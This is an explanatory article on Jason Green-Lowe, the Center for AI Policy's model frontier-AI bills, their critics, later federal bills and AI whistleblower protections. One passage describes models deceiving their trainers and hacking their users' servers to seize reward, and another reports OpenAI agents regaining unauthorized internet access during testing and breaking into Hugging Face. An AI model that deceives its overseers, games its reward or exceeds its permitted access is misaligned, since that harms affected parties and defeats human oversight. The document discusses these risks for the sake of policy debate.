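# Jason Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy's push for frontier AI legislation

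## Who Jason Green-Lowe is and why he wanted binding federal rules

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington lobbying group that asked Congress for binding safety rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. CAIP launched in June 2023 and closed in 2025 for lack of money. It was a 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that may lobby without the limits set on charities, though gifts to it are not tax deductible. Its main product was a model bill, a complete draft law that legislators could adopt or borrow from. In *Please Donate to CAIP*, a fundraising appeal he posted in May 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that the group's mission was to directly convince Congress to pass "strong" AI safety legislation. By that he meant laws that would change developers' incentives enough that they would be less likely to build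 or release extremely dangerous systems.

Green-Lowe came to AI policy from a fairly ordinary legal practice. After a political science degree at Yale, he graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010, then worked for small firms whose clients had claims over injuries, firings and evictions. He litigated product safety cases and advised homeless shelters on the federal regulations that come with their funding. He learned from litigation how many loopholes can keep a law from producing a just result, but he also learned from compliance work why red tape does harm. He had also done some data science, modelling housing prices, fines and election results, and had coded neural networks.

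By Jason Green-Lowe's own account, four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which hired him as legislative director. CAIP's launch announcement of August 2023 lists him in that post, under Thomas Larsen as chief executive. Green-Lowe later became executive director, and CAIP's *Jason Green-Lowe* page lists more than sixty articles, letters and press releases under his name between April 2024 and April 2025. He is now a senior research manager at MATS, a research training programme, according to its *Jason Green-Lowe* page.

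### The dangers he had in mind

The 2025 appeal lists three risks: bioweapons, intelligence explosions and gradual disempowerment. In the bioweapons scenario, a terrorist uses AI to design a protein sequence that would work as a weapon, pays a company that sells synthetic DNA to make it, and has the result mailed to a throwaway address.

Once AI systems can do AI research, they might start an intelligence explosion, in which each system builds a better one at an accelerating pace until they reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which a thousand genius-level "virtual engineers" in a data center all work on making themselves smarter.

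In gradual disempowerment, people hand work and decisions to AI piece by piece, without any attack and perhaps without anyone noticing, until they no longer have much say in anything important. Green-Lowe saw early signs of it in everyday things such as fake AI-written product reviews and the AI-themed advertisements of the 2025 Super Bowl. He granted that total disempowerment would require a great deal of job loss.

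Green-Lowe admitted that a law would help with some of these dangers more than others. Some disempowerment would be slow enough for Congress to respond in the normal way, and some explosions would be too fast for any realistic government response to affect them. He wanted rules made in advance mostly for the cases in between, where a rogue system or a reckless developer needs days or weeks to do damage.

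The second danger, and partly the third, rests on a claim about loss of control. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) explains that developers correct a model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which reviewers look at thousands of responses and training makes the ones they like more common. This works tolerably while the reviewers understand more than the model does. Once the model is smarter than its trainers, it can learn to tell them what they want to hear and then pursue other goals after release. Green-Lowe compares it to a teenager who has become a good liar and still disagrees with the house rules. Such an AI is "misaligned", meaning that its goals are not the ones its makers intended. He wrote that if it were asked to hack an enemy's servers, it might hack its user's servers instead, because that is the easier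 way to get control of its own reward.

Forecasts about advanced AI from Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy varied. In October 2023, Larsen (2023), who then ran the center, told a federal advisory committee that there was a significant chance of AI posing significant threats to national security within three to ten years. In April 2024, the center's *There's Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* (2024) put genius-level military AI possibly five to ten years away, and genius-level advice at the press of a button within a generation. That November, replying to reports that progress was slowing, Green-Lowe argued that a slowdown would most likely mean superintelligence in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he wrote that nobody knew whether it would come in 2027, 2037 or 2047.

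These forecasts are of somewhat different things, so it is hard to say that he changed his mind. In any case, he had based his argument on a serious chance of catastrophe and a cheap way to reduce it, not on a date. He valued a human life at $1 million, which makes a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths worth $1 trillion, and he put the cost of CAIP's policies at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. On those numbers, the rules are worth their cost if each year of them cuts the risk of such a disaster by only about one in a million. But the 0.1% is an assumption, and a reader who doubts that an audit would catch a dangerous system has no reason to accept even that small reduction.

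### Why companies would not do it themselves

Green-Lowe wanted binding rules because an executive who releases a model early captures much of the profit, market share and glory, but bears only a small part of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. He thought the same incentives had once produced cars without seat belts and children's pajamas that caught fire. Courts correct these incentives only weakly. A customer who wants ChatGPT has to pay for it, but a bystander injured by it has to find a lawyer and sue, and most people with a claim never do.

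Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that stops to test falls behind rivals that keep shipping. Larsen had already told the advisory committee in 2023 that not everyone would adopt voluntary standards and that the standards might be too weak. Green-Lowe argued that if a single reckless release can cause a catastrophe, a voluntary standard fails when even one developer capable of such a release stays out. It also fails if every developer signs and one later abandons it after deciding that circumstances have changed.

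As an example of a broken promise, he said OpenAI had reneged on a pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research. The pledge was a little narrower than that. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that when OpenAI announced its "Superalignment" team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close, and that the leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had defined how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. On the most generous reading, OpenAI still had three years to deliver when it disbanded the team in May 2024, though the remaining time mattered little once the team was gone. The sources were anonymous and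 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly on leaving that it had at times been struggling for compute.

Green-Lowe took the resignations as evidence too. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm*, from May 2024, argues against the cynical theory that safety warnings are a ploy to get regulation that hurts competitors, on the grounds that people running a ploy do not give up large salaries and put their stock at risk. The resignations are decent evidence that the researchers meant what they said, but they don't settle whether the researchers were right about the danger. The compute pledge was also a promise to spend money, which is easier to quietly neglect than a promise to hold back a model that has failed a safety test. The episode does support his remark about consequences. He noted that a year later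 OpenAI had paid no financial penalty and seemed to have no more trouble raising money or hiring people to build more capable models.

Green-Lowe also distrusted OpenAI's leadership. The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) complains that OpenAI's chief executive openly called for regulation in 2023 and then, after the company had tripled its lobbying budget, asked for public subsidies for chip factories and data centers. In 2025, Green-Lowe saw OpenAI's legal campaign to loosen its nonprofit parent's control as a sign that the company meant to pursue profit even more recklessly.

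The restructuring ended up less complete than that. Lima-Strong (2025), in *5 Policy Questions Prompted by OpenAI's Restructuring*, reported that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) and that the nonprofit would keep control of it. State attorneys general also obtained commitments on safety decisions. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the deal, describes in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) how OpenAI's AI agents regained unauthorized access to the internet during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. The commitments to the attorneys general, which were firmer than a blog post but weaker than a statute, did not prevent the attack.

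### Why Congress

If companies will not bind themselves, some public body has to do it, and Green-Lowe went through the candidates. A president can act quickly, but the next president can cancel the order, as happened to Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. A higher authority can overrule a court decision or a state law. For state laws the danger is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, or simply pressure from Washington of the kind that California's members of Congress put on their governor over SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. States are also poor next to the companies. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, by his figures, against $20 million for the entire civil division of California's justice department. (Lobbying and litigation are different things to spend money on, so the comparison is loose, but it gives an idea of the scale.)

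That leaves Congress, which can overrule all of these and very rarely repeals its own laws. But in May 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that no federal law required AI developers to guard against existential risks, and that a company could legally release a model without running any safety tests or even claiming that the model was safe.

Durability is a doubtful advantage in a field that changes this fast, because a bad law would last too. A former colleague's account of CAIP's closure, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, lists "locking in a flawed regulatory regime" among the ways that advocacy can backfire. Green-Lowe replied that waiting would not help, since the technology would be changing even faster later, and that a law that went out of date in 2032 might still have prevented an engineered pandemic in 2028. His argument is fairly persuasive for laws that become useless with age, but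 it applies less well to a law that sets up the wrong regulator, which Congress would be just as slow to repeal.

### Would the US lose to China?

The holdout argument has an awkward consequence. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a federal law leaves out all the developers in other countries, and above all those in China. Green-Lowe supported binding international agreements and thought that the US would negotiate them more easily after regulating itself. But he also argued that the US should want careful testing even without a treaty, and he put this in terms of three propositions:

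- **A:** China is rational enough to avoid building misaligned superintelligence of its own accord, in which case it is in America's selfish interest to behave responsibly too.
- **B:** Racing to superintelligence without adequate safeguards will nevertheless produce an AI that adopts its creators' values.
- **C:** China is so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it pass the US.

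He gave A a moderate chance of being true, and thought this outweighed the very small chance that B and C are both true. His argument is stronger because racing is only worthwhile if both are true. If B and C each had a one in five chance and were independent, for example, the chance of both would be one in twenty-five.

The argument depends mostly on B. If B is false, coming first brings no benefit, however narrow the American lead. The August 2024 article on the arms race compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, as likely to hurt the people who built it as their enemies. If A is false too, China builds the AI anyway and everybody loses, so American caution has gained little beyond some time. If B is true, the argument depends on C. The "three weeks" in C is Green-Lowe's own figure, and rules that held a model back for six months would make C much easier to believe.

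The three propositions also don't cover an AI that falls well short of superintelligence and stays mostly under control, but could still be a great military asset. Green-Lowe himself thought such systems were possible. In April 2024 he called genius-level AI advice a "total paradigm shift", more than an edge for one country. He answered that unreliable systems make poor weapons, and that nobody wants an AI near the nuclear arsenal if it sometimes confuses North Korea with Italy. That was a fair point about the chatbots of 2024, but it gets weaker as error rates fall.

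His second reply doesn't depend on any of the three propositions. He argued that much Chinese progress comes from copying American work, so a law that forced companies to secure their data centers and check their customers would slow China more than audits would slow the US. He offered no estimate of either effect. He also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had dismissed companies' threats to move abroad as "just theater". A commenter objected that investment could drift overseas even if the headquarters stayed. Green-Lowe replied in the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that he would trade "a little bit of American influence" for a lower risk of civilizational collapse, which is a more modest position than saying the rules would widen the American lead.

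### Why not a pause?

Other critics thought audits were far too mild and wanted a halt to superintelligence research. Green-Lowe wrote that a global moratorium would probably protect better than audits if anyone could enact and enforce it. But he said that when CAIP raised a ban or a pause with congressional staff, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talk of mandatory security audits got it invited back to see more senior people. This is one lobbyist's account of his own meetings, and he gave no count of how many went each way. It also describes 2025 or earlier, and what staff will listen to may have changed since.

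His compromise was to build the government's capacity to pause advanced AI development without asking for a pause. Green-Lowe pointed out that if the government decided to stop development tomorrow, it would not know who owned the chips or who was leasing the data centers, and it would have too few people able to work out which models counted as advanced. He thought it would take at least several months to hire experts, have them agree on standards and then gather the data. CAIP's model bill would start that work at once. The group's tone had softened somewhat since 2023, when its launch announcement spoke of a "stop button for AI" and said that governments would likely need to prevent unsafe development for multiple years. In 2025 Green-Lowe still wanted the government to be able to stop development, but he said plainly that CAIP was not advocating a pause.

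Green-Lowe does not seem to have revised any of these views since CAIP closed. He comes closest in an undated comment on his profile at LessWrong, a discussion forum, about whether job losses from AI will push politicians to act. In May 2025 he hoped to recruit people in many professions as they came to feel their livelihoods were under threat. He is more doubtful in the comment, where he observes that professors, lawyers, accountants and civil servants have all lost bargaining power over the past twenty years or so, and that not much changed in the policy world.

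## The model bill: permits, audits, chip monitoring and liability

CAIP wrote two versions of its model bill. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the 2024 bill) would have created a federal agency and required developers to get its permission at almost every stage of building a powerful model. The Responsible AI Act of 2025 (the 2025 bill) gave most of the checking to private auditors and kept a smaller office to review their work. CAIP first posted the 2024 bill in March 2024, on a page titled *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which links the bill to one part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI. The formal announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), followed on April 9.

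### The 2024 bill: an agency and four tiers

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the 2024 bill clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). The president would appoint the head of the new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. To attract technical staff, the agency could pay 150% of the normal federal base rate for many jobs.

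The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers:

- Low-concern systems have no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. At first, this meant any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale.) Their developers would owe the agency nothing.
- Medium-concern systems used at least 10^24 FLOP and have a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability. Their developers would register a training plan in advance and test the system every month. If it scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, they would have to stop training and report it.
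- High-concern systems have at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or are at or very near the frontier. Their developers would need permits.
- Extremely high-concern systems were left for the agency to define within a year, with deployment rules to follow within thirty months. The agency would consider, among other things, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned. Mowshowitz thought that no such system could pass with current methods.

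Mowshowitz also thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. In training, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^24 operations take about 700,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which a start-up can afford. But a start-up just over the threshold would have had to register and run tests, and would not have needed a permit.

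### Four permits for one model

The 2024 bill would require developers to get a government permit before each regulated step. Suppose a developer called Alder plans to spend $1.2 billion training a general-purpose frontier model. Alder would first need a hardware permit for its particular cluster of chips, and a new one if it enlarged the cluster substantially. Its application for a training permit would then state its maximum computing budget, the capabilities it expected and why, and its plans for halting if the model turned out differently or tried to escape. A third permit would let it possess the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and a fourth would let it deploy the final version to a specified set of users.

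For each application, the agency would pick three human "AI Judges" at random. They would take advice from private technical evaluators and decide within 60 days. If Alder made its four applications one after another and each panel took the full 60 days, it would wait 240 days. A panel could also demand changes or attach conditions, such as an outside audit or liability insurance. Alder could take a refusal to an appeals board and then to the courts.

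The panels would have scored each application instead of checking it against fixed requirements. One factor was the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz objected that the agency could therefore refuse a company that had followed every rule, and that officials might use this to shut out newcomers or, for example, Elon Musk. He admitted that companies can game fixed rules, and that rules strict enough to withstand gaming would burden everyone more, but he still wanted more hard requirements and fewer points. The difference matters a lot to Alder, which would have spent most of its $1.2 billion before it learned whether it could deploy anything.

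Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had a more basic objection. He called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a rule that requires official permission before publishing. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark, replied mostly that Cato raises false alarms about every bill, which doesn't answer the legal point. Mark and Scher give Duffield some support in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), where they argue that restricting a model's open release, or access to it through an API (the interface that lets outside software use it), would be an administrative prior restraint. They are not hostile to regulation, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. But they also think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Courts are very suspicious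 of prior restraints but don't strike down every one, so the deployment permit would have faced some legal risk, though "abjectly" is too strong.

### Weather models and open weights

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Among other things, he charged that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the bill "explicitly exempts" benign systems such as weather models.

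The bill covers weather models with a fast-track form of less than two pages. It lists weather forecasting among the uses that should qualify, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and several others. Green-Lowe overstated his case, because a form is not an exemption. But Chilson's wording suggests a much heavier burden than two pages, and a weather model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start in the lowest tier and need no form. Mowshowitz worried instead that the fast track depended too much on what a system was for and too little on what it could do, so a developer might get a powerful model through by describing it as a recommendation engine.

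Chilson's second charge was about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and ensure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, but his evidence was that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which doesn't address tracking. The bill's scoring factors for weights include whether the applicant knows its customers' real identities, and the factors for deployment include a plan for traceability. These factors apply only to high-concern systems, so Chilson was roughly right about the most powerful open models but wrong if he meant every hobby project.

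The deployment criteria would have been even harder to meet. Mowshowitz concluded that an open-weight model fails five of the eight, because users can train away its alignment and its developer cannot trace copies, keep them out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent dangerous modifications or shut the model down. Under the bill, the panels could not have rejected open models automatically and would have had to weigh the benefits of open development, but he could not see how a high-concern model with open weights would be approved. He thought this was the right outcome and that the bill should have said so more bluntly. Readers who think open release is worth its risks will see these failures as a reason to oppose the bill.

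### Chips, emergencies and prison

The 2024 bill would also have created a registry of high-performance AI chips. Chilson pointed out that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without filing the right form would have committed a crime. The rule would have meant ordinary paperwork for large data centers, but it would have been harsh on someone passing on a single chip.

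The bill would have let the president declare an emergency and suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium. The declaration could have lasted up to a year without the agreement of Congress. Green-Lowe argued that without powers settled in advance, officials might do too little because they were unsure what the law allowed, or overreact and nationalize all advanced AI over a marginal threat.

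Chilson wrote that the agency's administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe answered that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Mowshowitz's summary of the emergency clause covers only the president's powers, so it does not settle who was right. Both might be right, if an order could last six months but ended after two unless the president approved it. In that case Chilson left out an important condition. Even on Green-Lowe's account, an appointed official could close the industry for two months without the president's approval.

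The bill would have imposed 10 to 25 years in prison on a developer who trained a model after a panel had refused it a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions, or defied an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would have been only a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz noted that a developer who expected a refusal would therefore be better off not applying.

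### Rules that Congress could not easily stop

Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can reject an agency's regulation, and the agency may not then reissue it in "substantially the same" form. Under the 2024 bill, a regulation would count as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a rule that carried a $1 million fine, the agency could reissue it with a $1.2 million fine and no other changes. The agency could also skip the usual 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect if it decided this was necessary to contain a major security risk. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, called the 20% rule "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

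Chilson went further and wrote that the bill tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act. It did not quite do that, since Congress kept its power to pass a resolution of disapproval. He was more accurate about what he called a one-way ratchet. When the agency made its rules stricter, a court could weaken them only with clear and convincing evidence that this would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The drafters presumably knew how difficult it is to prove that something will not be dangerous.

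### What changed in 2025

Green-Lowe described the 2025 bill as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. Republicans by then controlled both Congress and the White House. According to the Center for AI Policy's April 2025 announcement, the bill exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. The $1 billion cutoff is about 700 times the cost of the old 10^24 threshold, which was roughly $1.4 million, although the old threshold triggered only registration and tests.

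Alder, with its $1.2 billion model, would still be covered. It would hire an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards or refuse a deployment permit. CAIP's description no longer includes the three judges, and the permit it describes comes at the end, before deployment. A rival that spent $900 million would not need an audit, even for an equally capable model.

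Green-Lowe wanted audits to be compulsory because outside evaluators have little bargaining power when a company can do without them. Companies often gave them too little time and a preview version instead of the final model. If Alder could not deploy without a satisfactory audit, the auditor could insist on proper access. But Alder would presumably pay the auditor, who might want its business again next year, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend a good deal on whether the federal office could recognize a weak audit.

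Moving the main check to deployment also weakened the bill against some of the dangers Green-Lowe cared about most. A company could use a model internally for months to speed up its own AI research before seeking to release it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in testing. The 2024 bill's training permit would have dealt with such cases more directly. The $900 million threshold would also exempt increasingly capable models as training gets cheaper.

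The 2025 bill had lighter chip rules. Wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report, and the largest data centers would have to meet minimum security standards and check who their customers were. The bill kept the emergency powers and added a provision for compensating innocent parties. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still calls the bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress, but also roughly the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of survival. The group offered to help with compromise bills or with individual parts of its own bill, and did not mind who got the credit.

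### Who pays when something goes wrong

Both editions included liability rules. The 2024 bill gave AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It added strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless, with an exception for genuine error. Developers could not avoid liability by showing that their model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Mowshowitz supported liability in principle but thought the bill set it about as high as it sanely could.

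As Green-Lowe describes it, the 2025 bill would make model developers, plug-in makers and users jointly and severally liable for catastrophes to which more than one of them contributed. An injured party could then collect all its damages from any one of those responsible. He wanted to stop developers from "delegating" their responsibility to business partners with too little money to pay.

Suppose a small company makes a plug-in that lets Alder's model run water-treatment plants, and a failure causes $1.5 billion of tangible damage. A court finds the plug-in maker 70% responsible and Alder 30%, but the plug-in maker has only $20 million. If each party owed only its own share, Alder would pay $450 million and the plug-in maker its $20 million, leaving the victims $1.03 billion short. Under joint and several liability, Alder also pays the shortfall, for a total of $1.48 billion, and the victims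 recover everything. If Alder had put the yearly chance of such a failure at one in a thousand, this rule would have raised its expected cost from $450,000 to $1.48 million a year, giving it good reason to look harder at what its partners were building.

The federal government could sue on the public's behalf when a model created a major security risk. Groups of people could sue under the bill only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages. This threshold excludes minor suits, but also suits over some very serious accidents. If the water-treatment failure had cost $600 million, for example, its victims would have had to rely on whatever other law applied.

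Green-Lowe wanted liability as well as permits because the government will never know as much about a model as the company that built it. A developer that has its permit but could still lose $1.48 billion has a reason to act on what it knows. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because no company can pay out more than it is worth and no courts would be left after a collapse of civilization, so permits have to provide most of the protection against them.

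Other groups have since proposed similar rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability along the chain of companies involved.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which had some of the model bill's provisions. The draft ran to 269 pages and would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It included transparency rules and a system of independent auditors that a federal center would administer, according to LawAI's commentary. The American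 Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that developers would not need government approval before deployment.

In July, the pair turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office describes in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Department would license private verifiers, and each very large frontier developer would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order restricting the model. The act would also preempt state law, though more narrowly than the draft did, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require an annual report on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies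 they audit.

The official summary describes no general deployment permit, the largest difference from CAIP's bills. Under the 2025 bill, Alder would have had to wait until the federal office was satisfied. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could release its model once it had met its other duties, and the government would have to step in to stop it. Slow or undecided officials would therefore keep the model off the market under the 2025 bill but not under the FRONTIER Act. In practice, the government has already gone further than the FRONTIER Act would. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, creating a de facto licensing scheme without a law like the one CAIP proposed.

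The similarities are not evidence that CAIP influenced the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea of licensed private verifiers to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in April 2023, two months before CAIP launched. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as H.R. 9925, with the status "Introduced".

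## What he and CAIP said about other AI laws and policies

Most of the measures that Green-Lowe and CAIP commented on were much weaker than their own model bill, but they still supported many of them. When politicians presented a measure as the main response to advanced AI, Green-Lowe asked whether it put enforceable duties on frontier developers, and he complained when it did not. He and CAIP were more forgiving of small measures, particularly those that would give the government more information about what was happening inside the companies. Of these, they discussed whistleblower protection in the most detail.

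### Whistleblowers

US federal law has separate whistleblower statutes for aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety but none for AI, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by CAIP and three other organizations. An engineer who learns that her employer is about to release a dangerous model may also have nothing illegal to report. AI employees have had to rely on securities law instead. In July 2024, a group at OpenAI filed a complaint arguing that a company that breaks its public safety commitments has misled its investors. That argument would not help employees of a company that made no such commitments.

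State law gives whistleblowers little help. Forty-four states forbid firing people for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have expected whistleblowers to name a specific statute that the employer broke. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose internal tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misstates the test results. An employee who quietly told the right government agency might have no legal remedy if the company then fired her.

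Green-Lowe argued for closing this gap in *Silicon Sentinels*, a 2025 Liberty University Law Review article he wrote with Fehrenbach and Reddish. The article is about the information asymmetry between developers, who know far more about their models, and the officials who might regulate them. Wilson and colleagues take several causes of the asymmetry from the article. Capabilities change quickly, models are hard to understand even from the inside and fairly cheap to steal, agencies have few technical staff, and people on Capitol Hill and in Silicon Valley don't trust each other. Regulators can demand documents but have to know which ones to ask for, which an employee who ran a failed test already knows.

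*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the same article and adds that in other industries, whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud, compared with only 16.5% for internal audits. AI whistleblowers may not be as effective, because fraud is easier to recognize than a dangerous model.

The joint report calls for a law that would protect anyone who reports, internally or to the government, that a company is breaking the law, creating a significant risk to the public or going back on its public commitments. Such a law would have protected someone at OpenAI who reported that the Superalignment team was not getting the computing power it had been promised. Employees who were honestly mistaken would still be protected. Employees could also refuse work that they reasonably thought was illegal or dangerous. If a fired whistleblower made a basic case of retaliation, the employer would have to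 prove that the firing had nothing to do with the whistleblowing.

The same rules would cover contractors, unpaid advisers, board members and interns, since outsiders do much of the testing. Companies would have to tell people about these rights and could not use nondisclosure agreements or mandatory arbitration to take them away.

Wilson and colleagues also wanted a deadline for deciding whistleblower complaints. The joint report proposed letting whistleblowers take their cases to a federal court, with a jury, if the Labor Department had not decided within 180 days. Their example came from aviation, where a worker who suffers retaliation for raising a safety concern has 90 days to complain to the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration. John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, waited nearly four years for the agency's investigation to end and another three before his deposition.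 He died by suicide on the third day of the deposition. The proposal would have spared Barnett years of waiting for the agency, although federal lawsuits can also take years.

Companies often object that whistleblowers will give away trade secrets. The joint report responds that an employee can usually describe the result of a safety test without revealing how the company trained the model, and can take anything more sensitive to the government alone. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already allows such disclosures to the government when the information concerns a violation of the law. The exemption doesn't cover dangers that break no law, so the report recommends that Congress widen it.

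They also found few cases of whistleblowers harming a company by exposing real secrets. Their best recent tech example is Theranos, where whistleblowers revealed that the company's blood tests did not work. All this responds well to worries about competitors and newspapers, but it is less reassuring about foreign spies, who would have one more place to look for the details of frontier models.

CAIP and its partners endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on May 15, 2025. Jay Obernolte introduced the House version. The act would protect people who report federal violations, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. *The Future of AI Regulation* (Smulison) lists both bills as still pending. Sayidali, Ganz and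 Koch were still asking Congress to strengthen them in August 2026, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

The act is narrower than CAIP's list, most obviously because it doesn't cover broken public commitments. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the act but want to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, since an employer could cite even a feeble response as a defense. They also note that the act would not cover researchers at evaluation groups who test a company's model without working for that company. This omission would matter a good deal under CAIP's 2025 bill, which relies on outside auditors.

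Bullock and Arnold think the act would probably not protect people who report "highly speculative future harms". An evaluator who got a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent would have a strong claim to protection, while one who only suspected that a model was hiding its goals would have a weak claim, even though Green-Lowe took that danger very seriously too.

The act would require only that developers not retaliate against whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold see this as an advantage because a company can comply without changing its products. But for the same reason, the act would not make any model safer unless someone acted on what whistleblowers reported. Ganz and Koch say an agency with the power to act on those reports is equally important, and CAIP's model bill would have created one.

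### Federal policy up to 2024

In an op-ed, Green-Lowe praised Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as "a thoughtful vision for how to govern the technology" but called its lack of enforcement "a dangerous mistake". The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but it gave no agency the power to stop a release.

He was harsher about the Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024. After a year of listening sessions, Chuck Schumer and three other senators produced a 31-page outline encouraging committees to consider various kinds of legislation. It proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense, and the tech industry was delighted, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

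In the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), Green-Lowe complained that the senators had still not drafted any legislation and had only urged Congress to "analyze" the risks. He pointed to CAIP's 2024 bill as an example of what they could have written. The comparison was a little unfair, because the senators, unlike CAIP, needed something both parties could sign. But he was right that the country had spent a year on the subject without getting a bill.

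Six weeks later, the Supreme Court stopped requiring courts to defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The Center for AI Policy responded that Congress would need to give an AI safety regulator its authority explicitly. Green-Lowe now had another reason to want duties written into the statute, because a vague law would have been much easier for a developer to challenge.

CAIP commended the House task force report of December 2024 as a "landmark", though it put no duties on anyone either, and added that more work would be needed to develop appropriate laws. By his usual standard, Green-Lowe might have dismissed the report too. The praise may have been mostly diplomacy. Three weeks later, CAIP posted an op-ed from The Hill under Green-Lowe's name, titled *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety*.

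CAIP was similarly generous to several other federal measures:

| Measure | CAIP's position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Applauded it for buying a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation" | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| Annual defense authorization act for 2025 | Called it valuable but incomplete | Became law in December 2024 |
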